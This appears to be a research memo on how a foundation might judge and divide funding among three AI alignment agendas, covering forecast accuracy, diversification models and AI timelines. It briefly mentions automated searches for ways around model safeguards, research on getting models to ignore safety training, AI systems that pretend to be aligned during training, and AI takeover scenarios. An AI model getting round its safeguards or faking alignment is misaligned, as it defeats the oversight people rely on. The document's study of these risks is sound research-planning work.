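How well a ranking works depends on r, the correlation between a funder's estimates and the true values. The foundation can't calculate its own r because it has no past agendas with known payoffs, but others have kept records of similar judgments. Grantmakers have predicted what their grantees would achieve, reviewers have scored proposals for research that later produced publications, and Anthropic has set public target dates for its safety work. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether experts and AI models can predict the results of AI experiments.

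### The Brier score

Suppose an officer gives a 70% chance that a grantee will hire two engineers by June. The Brier score of her prediction is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores 0.09 if the grantee makes the hires and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and her overall score is the average across her predictions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

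Forecasts need both calibration and resolution to score well. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Suppose 50 of 100 grantees will meet their milestones. An officer who gives every grantee a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a funder choose between them. Her colleague gives a 70% chance to 50 grantees, of whom 35 succeed, and a 30% chance to the other 50, of whom 15 succeed. He is also perfectly calibrated, and a funder could use his forecasts to choose.

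If b is the share of all the events that happen, the score splits into

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b).

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events assigned that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. The colleague's frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 are both 0.2 away from b, so his resolution is 0.04 and his score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.21.

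### Predictions about grants

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports an average Brier score of 0.217. Prieto's slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), break the score down into miscalibration (0.004) minus resolution (0.037) plus outcome uncertainty (0.250). The staff were well calibrated, but their resolution was low.

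| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were clearly overconfident only when they were almost certain. That finding comes from eight predictions, five of which came true. Someone who is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer out of eight right only about 4% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real, but eight predictions are too few to estimate its size.

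The low resolution is easiest to see between 50% and 80%. Events that the staff gave a 50–60% chance happened 64% of the time, and events they gave a 70–80% chance happened only slightly more often, at 69%. About two-thirds of the resolution comes from the 28% of predictions that were either at most 30% or above 80%. If the foundation's officers are similar, their strong opinions deserve much more weight than their mild preferences.

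Dividing the resolution by b(1 − b) and taking the square root gives the correlation between outcomes and forecasts after correcting any miscalibration. For Open Philanthropy it is about 0.38, which is respectable for predictions that mostly took seconds or minutes to make. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote its internal forecasting guide, suspects that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that better resolution requires gathering information about each case. Prieto wasn't sure that gathering it would be worth the extra time.

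The true figure may be lower than 0.38. Staff usually chose which events to predict and later scored the predictions themselves, so they could pick easy events and score unclear cases in their own favor, perhaps without noticing. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and 115 more were not assessed, some because they were vaguely worded. Staff's choice of events may also explain why predictions about the distant future were about as accurate as those about the near future. Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have made them only when the outcome seemed fairly predictable.

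The predictions were also mostly about milestones, such as whether a grantee would have staff in two more European countries, or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant (which the forecaster could influence). They help estimate whether a grantee will do what it planned, but not how much good the work will do. Prieto similarly warns in his slides that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance.

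GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) is a smaller record of the same kind. It covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For instance, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell also found that its researchers and the organizations it works with were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, for example, it forecast what its updated analysis of a water program would find by April 2023, but by then it didn't have enough new data to do the update.

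### Peer-review scores

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of peer reviewers score grant applications, and the agency converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best. It then funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) discusses two studies of the same NIH data whose findings seem to conflict on whether the scores are useful.

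The original study, from 2015, covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These figures control for the applicants' publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers were not just rewarding well-known applicants.

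Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

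The two results are closer than they look. In the original study, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Without adjusting for the applicants' records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer citations, or about 54. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation of citations, which implies a correlation of about 0.09, so the score explains about 1% of the variation in citations. A score can therefore be associated with a 19% difference in average citations and still be almost no help in predicting how any single grant will do.

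Both studies looked only at funded grants, so their data leave out the seriously flawed proposals, which reviewers can usually tell from sound ones. If scores and outcomes followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 among the best-scored fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be able to identify the top 2% and the weak applications but not to rank those in between, where the NIH has to draw its funding line. They add that even the agreement about the top 2% may partly reflect the advantages that established scientists already have.

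The foundation's three applicants have already passed a screening, so its staff are probably working in the range where reviewers do worst. With r = 0.09, choosing the best-looking of ten agendas beats a random pick by only 0.14 standard deviations on average. But a weak signal is worth more when a few successes account for most of the value. In the NIH data, grants with nearly perfect scores produced about 0.05 more papers each in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile did. That difference is about equal to the total number of such papers the average grant produced.

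### Dates

The staff also need to know whether an agenda will be ready before the deadline. People tend to expect their own projects to go as planned even when they know most similar projects have run late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their honors theses when they would submit them. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students submitted by the date they predicted. They also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only about half finished by that date.

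Even so, predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77. Students who expected to take longer generally did, so their supervisor could have predicted the order of submission quite well and got useful dates by multiplying every estimate by 1.6. In a later study of everyday tasks, the correlations were lower, at 0.36 for schoolwork and 0.48 for other jobs.

When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and only 7% were about past experience. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their predictions with relevant past experiences. The foundation could ask A's engineers how long their last three tools took and how long they had expected them to take. C's mathematicians can answer the same question about theorems they have proved, but they have never finished a theory of agents. A student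 who keeps working will almost certainly finish a thesis eventually, but C may never succeed, and multiplying its forecast by a correction factor can't account for that possibility.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* provides some recent dates for AI safety work. The company sets public goals and hopes they will help it coordinate large efforts across departments (Anthropic, 2026). The outcomes below come from the roadmap's update log and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026). Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

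| Goal | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1 | Done by April 2 |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | May 15, later September 30 | Finished September 30 |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30 | Finished September 30 |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Done by July 8 |
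| Automated search for ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6 |
| More systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | October 1 | Partly done, retired October 19 |

Anthropic postponed the May date for its work on a secure research environment by four and a half months. It did so because it moved the staff to other security improvements that it thought would do more good, not because the work was going slowly. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, a central part of the plan, would be feasible within one or two years.

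Anthropic set a goal of using automated search to beat the outside participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding ways around its safeguards. It had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal and warned that "progress may be hard to predict" on this research problem. The automated search finished almost three months early. In a comparison on biological weapons questions, it matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases.

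This is a much better record than the students', though Anthropic both wrote the goals and decided whether it had met them. For example, it says it "broadly achieved" the work on a secure environment, although it gave little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan. All seven goals were also due in less than a year, so they are weak evidence about a theory that may take decades.

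There is surprisingly little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined the track record of forecasts made at least ten years in advance and found that very little could be learned from it. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can at least be checked (the true figure was about 370). But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare their forecasts with.

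The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies avoid most of these problems. Muehlhauser points out that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's 2005 book fell toward chance, and by less than he had expected, though people often cite the book for the claim that it falls all the way to chance within about five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but only on some questions, and nobody has tested whether it would help with a question about agenda C.

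### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI research is closer to the foundation's problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts and had five judge each of 45 pairs about language models. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

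Forty-five pairs are too few to prove that experts know nothing, since a group whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about 9% of the time. But the experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without the training it had done no better than chance. Its accuracy was about the same when the older idea had won, which suggests it had not simply learned to prefer newer ideas, which usually win in published papers. On unpublished ideas it was right 63.6% of the time.

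Newer models do much better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then tested them. Five models saw each idea and its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, made predictions that explained 49% of the variance in the 269 usable results, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. It correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, its top-ranked idea would on average deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain.

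Forecast accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variance for a task about toxic comments but only 39% for one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on another. A funder who tested a forecaster on only one kind of work could therefore badly misjudge its skill on another.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with imperfect information will miss part of the largest effects, because some of what made them large was unforeseeable. But a funder starts with the prediction and needs to know what result to expect. From the reported figures, each extra standard deviation Opus 5.5 predicted went with an actual gain of only about 0.8. The funder should therefore shrink the predictions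 by about a fifth, as Karnofsky's correction would suggest, rather than scale them up.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to the foundation's subject. Its forecaster gives the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset will make the model misbehave in a particular way, such as by deceiving its users. The paper reports that these predictions are much more accurate than chance, even though the forecaster has no access to the model. Forecasts like these could help A's engineers decide which systems to test first, but they don't address whether better monitoring would reduce the risk from advanced AI.

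### Research whose successes nobody scores

All of these records come from work with some agreed measure of the outcome. Experiments have benchmark scores, theses have submission dates, and NIH grants have citations, although citations measure attention more than benefit. Agenda C has no comparable measure, which isn't unusual. Gigerenzer and colleagues say there are no well-attested methods for measuring the long-term benefits of curiosity-driven research. They mention that the European Research Council funded work on mRNA vaccines for cancer years before the COVID-19 pandemic gave it another use, a case much like the grant behind RSA.

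The biases in these records probably carry over to agenda C better than the skill does. Students, engineers and railway builders have all underestimated how long their work would take, and mathematicians probably do too. Skill seems to depend much more on feedback, and there are fewer than a dozen finished theories of agents to learn from. GPT-4.1 was no better than chance until it learned from thousands of past results. Similarly, in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which covered more than 2,600 AI experiments, records from the same research setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27.

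Recent results on AI research judgment have the same limitation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing which experiments to run. The best model matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Agenda A has many such problems, and Agenda C has almost none. Agenda B has some, since interpretability researchers have published a few goals that outsiders can check.

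So r is probably lower for C than for A. It could be close to zero, or even negative if the staff consistently prefer theories whose benefits are easy to explain. To have a good chance of telling a correlation of 0.2 from zero using its own grants, the foundation would need about 190 agendas with known payoffs. If it funded ten a year, that would take nineteen years, plus however long the last ones took to succeed or fail.

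In the meantime, the staff can score predictions about smaller steps, such as whether C's mathematicians will prove a certain theorem by next June or whether another group will adopt their definition of an agent. They can also predict what a trusted expert will think of the work in two years, as Open Philanthropy's staff have done. An officer who does well on these questions has earned some trust when she says C is making progress, but they don't test her judgment that a finished theory would be worth ten times as much as A's tools.

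## Spreading effort over several agendas

A funder that doubts its own estimates may fund several agendas a little instead of backing only the one that looks best. Diminishing returns can justify this even if the funder cares only about expected total benefit, because an agenda's tenth researcher may add less than its second. Not knowing which approach will work can also justify it. Dislike of risk, such as a board's dread of having backed a failure, usually can't justify it for such a funder.

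### Dislike of risk

Suppose a foundation can make a grant that is certain to do 4 units of good, or one with a 50% chance of doing 10 and otherwise none. The second grant is the better choice because it does 5 units of good on average, and a unit of good is worth the same whether it is the first or the tenth. A family has reason to be more cautious with its savings, because losing a dollar hurts it more than gaining one helps.

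The board is also one funder among many. If 100 foundations all make the safe grant, they do 400 units of good in total. If they all take the gamble, and the gambles are independent, they do 500 on average and more than 400 about 97% of the time. So if every board chooses the safe grant to protect its own record, the world is almost certainly worse off than if they had all gambled.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) say they have heard many donors defend splitting their gifts as a way to reduce risk. This defense works only if the donor dislikes risk in the difference she makes herself. If she dislikes risk in how the world as a whole turns out, splitting a small budget barely helps, because her grants are a tiny part of that risk. The paper argues that disliking risk in one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, which it defines as preferring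 whatever makes the world better.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) that people whose only aim is to do good may still reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes. One way to do this is to square the probability of reaching each level of good. If a foundation puts all its money on a 50% chance of 10 units, that counts as 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If it splits the money between two independent gambles, each with a 50% chance of paying 5, it has a 75% chance of at least 5 units and a 25% chance of 5 more, which counts as 0.56 × 5 + 0.06 × 5, or about 3.1. The split scores higher, although the expected good is 5 units either way.

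Buchak's view is coherent, but a funder who follows it is aiming for something other than the highest expected total. A funder who wants the highest expected total is indifferent between the split and the single gamble. If one of the two gambles is even slightly better, she should put everything on it.

### Diminishing returns

The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Philanthropic diversification* gives the standard argument against splitting, which it credits to Landsburg. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, so does her second, and so on until her money runs out. The argument fails when the gift is large enough relative to the charity that returns fall as she gives. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* therefore advises donors not to diversify among large charities that can absorb a lot of money, but to diversify among small start-ups.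 Research agendas with a handful of staff are much more like the start-ups.

The best split depends on how fast returns fall. Under Cotton-Barratt's prior, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. If an agenda has weight w and total effort x, one more researcher-year is worth about w/x. The best split makes w/x equal across agendas, since otherwise moving a researcher to an agenda with a higher w/x would help. Each agenda's share of the effort should therefore match its share of the weights. For example, with weights of 6:3:1, three agendas sharing 1,000 researcher-years would get 600, 300 and 100.

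An agenda's weight is the value of its success multiplied by how much doubling the effort on it raises its chance of success. In the earlier figures, doubling the effort adds 24 percentage points for A, 9 for B and 3 for C. If all three successes were equally valuable, the weights would be 8:3:1. If C's success were worth ten times as much as A's or B's, C would get nearly half of the effort.

Suppose 6:3:1 is correct but the staff get the smallest weight wrong. The last column gives the share of the budget that the field could lose and still do as much good as it does with the wrong weight, if it divided the rest correctly.

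| Weights used | Researcher-years | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 6:3:1 | 600, 300, 100 | 0% |
| 6:3:2 | 545, 273, 182 | 2.6% |
| 6:3:0.1 | 659, 330, 11 | 13% |
| Equal | 333 each | 18% |
| 6:3:10 | 316, 158, 526 | 34% |

Dividing effort by crude weights often works better than dividing it equally, unless the weights greatly exaggerate the value of a weak agenda. Mistakenly doubling the smallest weight does very little harm, and even cutting it to a tenth does less harm than an equal split. But overestimating it by a factor of more than about five and a half is worse than an equal split, because it takes so much effort from the stronger agendas.

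These are shares of the whole field's effort, and one funder's budget need not match them. Suppose other funders already support 700 researcher-years of the first agenda, 250 of the second and 50 of the third. One more researcher-year is then worth 6/700 in the first, 3/250 in the second and 1/50 in the third, so a foundation with one post to fund should give it to the third. A foundation with 50 researcher-years to allocate should put about 37 into the third, 13 into the second and none into the first. This uneven split makes the field as a whole more diversified.

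*Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, another forum post, similarly argues that a single altruist has little reason to balance stocks with bonds if other altruists already hold the bonds. Both arguments depend on people knowing what the others are doing. If ten foundations each fill the same funding gap in the same month, together they will give it too much money.

### When nobody knows which approach works

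Not knowing which approaches can work is a reason to split researchers among several agendas, because adding people to an approach that can't work won't make it succeed. But if each extra researcher added the same amount to an agenda's chance of success, the best plan would be to put everyone on the agenda where that increase was worth most, however unsure the funder was.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher modeled how scientists divide their effort in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that each chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. That method happens to be the wrong one, and the chemists still haven't found the structure.

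He gives each method a ceiling p, the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff. With n workers, the chance is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how much difference each worker makes. He assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can succeed. If there are N workers in all, the best number to put on the better method is

(kN + ln(p₁/p₂)) / 2k,

or all of them if the formula gives more than N.

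Suppose 100 chemists can work on two methods whose chances of success have ceilings of 60% and 30%, with k = 0.05. If everyone works on the better method, the chance of success is just under 60%. The best split, with 57 on the better method and 43 on the other, raises it to 83%. But if each worker made only a tenth as much difference, 100 people would leave even the better method well short of its ceiling, so all of them should work on it. Splitting makes sense when a field has enough people to get near the ceiling of its favorite approach.

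Scientists can divide their effort among methods without being ordered to. In another of Kitcher's hypothetical communities, chemists want only to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some therefore switch from the crowded method to the less promising one, where they would have fewer rivals. With the numbers above, about 72 end up on the more promising method and 28 on the other, which gives the community an 81% chance of success. A funder could get much the same effect by offering good positions in unpopular agendas. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and several later ones, finds that many of the benefits come from differences among the researchers.

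Kitcher thinks chemistry and geology were both better off for having a few holdouts, whatever one thinks of the holdouts' judgment. Joseph Priestley and a few others kept defending the mistaken theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston after most chemists had abandoned it. Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Geologists later accepted drift.

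### Nelson's prototypes

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force pay for several attempts at the same system when it wants a large advance, doesn't know which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject.

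Nelson supposed that the Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once and then develops one design, choosing a good one if it can. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise the design is poor and takes $100 million and 50 months to develop. Each month of delay costs a further $1 million.

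| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often keeps the Air Force from developing a poor design. When the cost of delay is included, a third prototype is also worth buying.

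Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is also poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. With these numbers, building prototypes in parallel is better only if each month of delay costs more than about $500,000. An alignment funder with a deadline has a strong reason to pay more for faster results.

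The atomic bomb project is Scherer's best-known case. US officials began with five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gas centrifuges were one of the two favorites in December 1941, but the officials canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so their early supporters were right about the technology but expected it to be ready too soon.

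Agenda A fits Nelson's conditions well. Its engineers could build three rough monitors, test all of them on planted misbehavior, and develop the best. Agenda C has no equivalent of a 20-month prototype. After 20 months, three teams of mathematicians might have three definitions of an agent and no test to choose between them. Funding all three teams could still be right for Kitcher's reason, but it would lack the savings that make Nelson's second prototype free.

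### Teams below a workable size

The first few researchers on an agenda often add less than later ones, because a lone researcher may spend the year building equipment or looking for someone to discuss the work with. Logarithmic returns rule this out, since they always make the first few researchers the most valuable.

Kitcher's paper has a second formula for this. Suppose a method needs m workers to reach its full chance of success. With a smaller team, let f be the team's size as a share of m. The team then achieves

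3f² − 2f³

of the full chance. Half the necessary team achieves half of it, but a tenth of the team achieves less than 3%.

Suppose the foundation has three research posts and is considering three new, equally promising agendas that each need six people. Putting one researcher on each agenda would achieve about 7% of its full chance of success, or 22% in total. Putting all three researchers on one agenda would achieve 50% of its full chance, more than twice as much. This is another reason for small funders to concentrate their effort.

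It also makes neglected agendas hard to rescue. In Kitcher's prize-seeking community, everyone may stay on the popular method because nobody gains by being the only one to leave. He suggests that autocratic laboratory directors can help, since a director who changes her mind takes her whole group with her. A funder can also move several researchers at once by offering to hire a team of six.

### Splitting without probabilities

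The economist Charles Manski has a rule for people who can't put a probability on success at all. It uses regret, which is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The rule, minimax regret, picks the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, applies it to a familiar option worth W and a new one worth anywhere from L to U. If W lies between L and U, the new option gets the share

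(U − W) / (U − L).

Suppose spending the whole budget on A is sure to do 2 units of good, while spending it all on C would do between 0 and 10. If everything goes to A and C would have done 10, the regret is 8. If everything goes to C and C does nothing, the regret is 2. Giving C 80% of the budget and A 20% makes the regret 1.6 in both extreme cases, and no other split has a smaller maximum regret.

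The rule needs no probabilities, but the guessed bounds determine the split. If C's payoff is at most 4 units, its share falls to 50%. If the maximum is 100, its share is 98%. If the range runs from −5 to 10, because the theory might also help people build dangerous systems, the share is 53%. C's largest possible payoff is about the hardest number to estimate, so the foundation has replaced one crude estimate with another.

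Ignoring probabilities can also greatly reduce the expected benefit. Suppose the staff think C has a 1% chance of producing 10 units and otherwise produces nothing. They expect 0.1 units from C and 2 from A. The rule still gives C 80%, so they can expect only 0.48 units in total, when choosing A alone would give them 2. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, shows that planners who have probabilities and want the highest average benefit put everyone on the option with the higher expected value. He offers minimax regret to planners who find no set of probabilities credible.

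Minimizing maximum regret may not give a single answer. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, studied choices based on noisy data that could not settle which option is best, even in unlimited amounts. They found that infinitely many decision rules minimize the maximum regret when the remaining uncertainty is severe enough.

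Manski's main illustration is an epidemic that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two drugs, know that exactly one works, and can't give both to the same patient. A health agency that gives each drug to half the population is certain to save half, while an agency that picks one drug saves everyone or nobody. In research on AI risk, however, everyone shares the outcome, so putting half the researchers on each agenda doesn't make half of humanity safe. Manski points out a similar difficulty with climate policy, where governments can try different rules for different emitters but all the emissions go into one atmosphere.

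### Agendas that fail for the same reason

Spreading effort over several agendas helps much less if they succeed and fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

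Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems that pretend to be aligned during training, or sudden jumps in capability. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit how companies already train models: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. But AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, have mostly different weaknesses. All but one of the techniques could fail if a model generalized from its training in dangerous ways.

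Dung and Mai base the comparison on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. A funder also can't tell from a count of weaknesses how likely each one is. But they are right that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one, as a small example shows.

Suppose three agendas each have a 20% chance of success, and one success is enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. Now suppose all three depend on the assumption that advanced AI will resemble today's neural networks, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each agenda has a 40% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it isn't. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 39%. A fourth agenda of the same kind would add 4 percentage points. An agenda that doesn't depend on the assumption would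 add 6 with only a 10% chance of success.

B depends heavily on the assumption, and A probably does to some extent. C might not, because its theory is supposed to hold for any system with goals. The foundation could ask each team what would have to be true of future AI for its work to matter, and look for an agenda whose answer differs from the others. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require forecasting which answer is right.

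### Work that more people can't shorten

Every calculation so far has treated ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a toy model in which they are very different. In it, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years, and the steps within each strand must be done in order.

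A field with 1,000 people would put in 1,000 researcher-years in its first year and still be 24 years from finishing. Forty people could finish just as soon, with four on the strands and 36 on everything else. If the deadline is 26 years away, somebody has to start the strands within a year, but the remaining work could wait two decades if 180 people were then available. A project that completed all 900 researcher-years of parallel work at once but brought the deadline two years closer would make success impossible, because the strands could no longer be finished in time. Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment even more.

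He thinks theoretical work is mostly serial, because it may take a new generation of researchers to replace a field's first, slightly wrong concepts. Observing how existing systems behave is mostly parallel. On this view, C should start early with a few people, and A can grow later. A split that follows this year's weights could therefore get the timing wrong even if the totals are right. But under the same model, C is worthless if the deadline is ten years away, because its strands would be less than half finished.

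The 25 years and the idea that people do all the thinking are both assumptions. Faster workers could shorten a strand, though adding more workers could not. If AI systems took every step five times as fast, a strand would take five years. Some kinds of theory may move very quickly, since the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three months after Claude's failed attempt. The steps where people have to decide whether a definition is any good would probably speed up least, and C has a lot of those.

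### Near and distant deadlines

C needs advanced AI to arrive late, but A can succeed even if it arrives soon, so choosing between them is partly a bet on when it arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, argues that a funder should weigh each arrival scenario by its probability and its leverage, meaning how much good the funder's work would do if that scenario came true.

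Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some people think the earliest scenario has the most leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and the danger of AI systems seizing control is greater. Taylor and MacAskill reply that later dates allow time for resources and understanding to grow. For instance, the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

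Taylor and MacAskill argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, a consideration they think others have neglected. Even without a takeover, the world might go badly for other reasons, such as a small group seizing power. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Taylor puts the value of avoiding takeover at 0.21 in the 2027 scenario, 0.27 in the 2035 one and 0.14 in the 2045 one. MacAskill's figures are much lower but also peak in 2035. By these estimates, before allowing for how likely each date is, a funder should prefer preparing for 2027 over 2035 only if it could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario (on Taylor's numbers) or 54% more (on MacAskill's).

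Here is how the foundation might use this. The probabilities and the risk reductions, which are in arbitrary units, are invented.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Value of avoiding takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Risk reduction from a post at A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Risk reduction from a post at C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying down each column and adding the products gives 0.24 for A and 0.26 for C. C is slightly ahead even though it does nothing in the first scenario and no more than A in the most likely one. If ten percentage points of probability move from 2045 to 2027, A leads 0.28 to 0.22.

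Taylor and MacAskill don't trust their own figures much, and say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, they could easily have put the most valuable future in the 2027 scenario. Their practical advice depends more on who is acting than on these figures. Experienced researchers who can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines, where talent is scarcer than money. Funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new organizations need time before they can use large sums well, and a slower transition might let funders pay for research by AI systems that people can still control. A foundation that hires someone new at the end of 2026 is in the funder's position, since much of the year before the earliest scenario's date will be gone by the time the new hire has learned the field.

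## Funding in stages and paying for information

A funder who spreads her money over several agendas still has to judge them all at the start. If she pays for a small part of the work first, she can put off the expensive decisions until she has seen some results.

### A pilot and the freedom to stop

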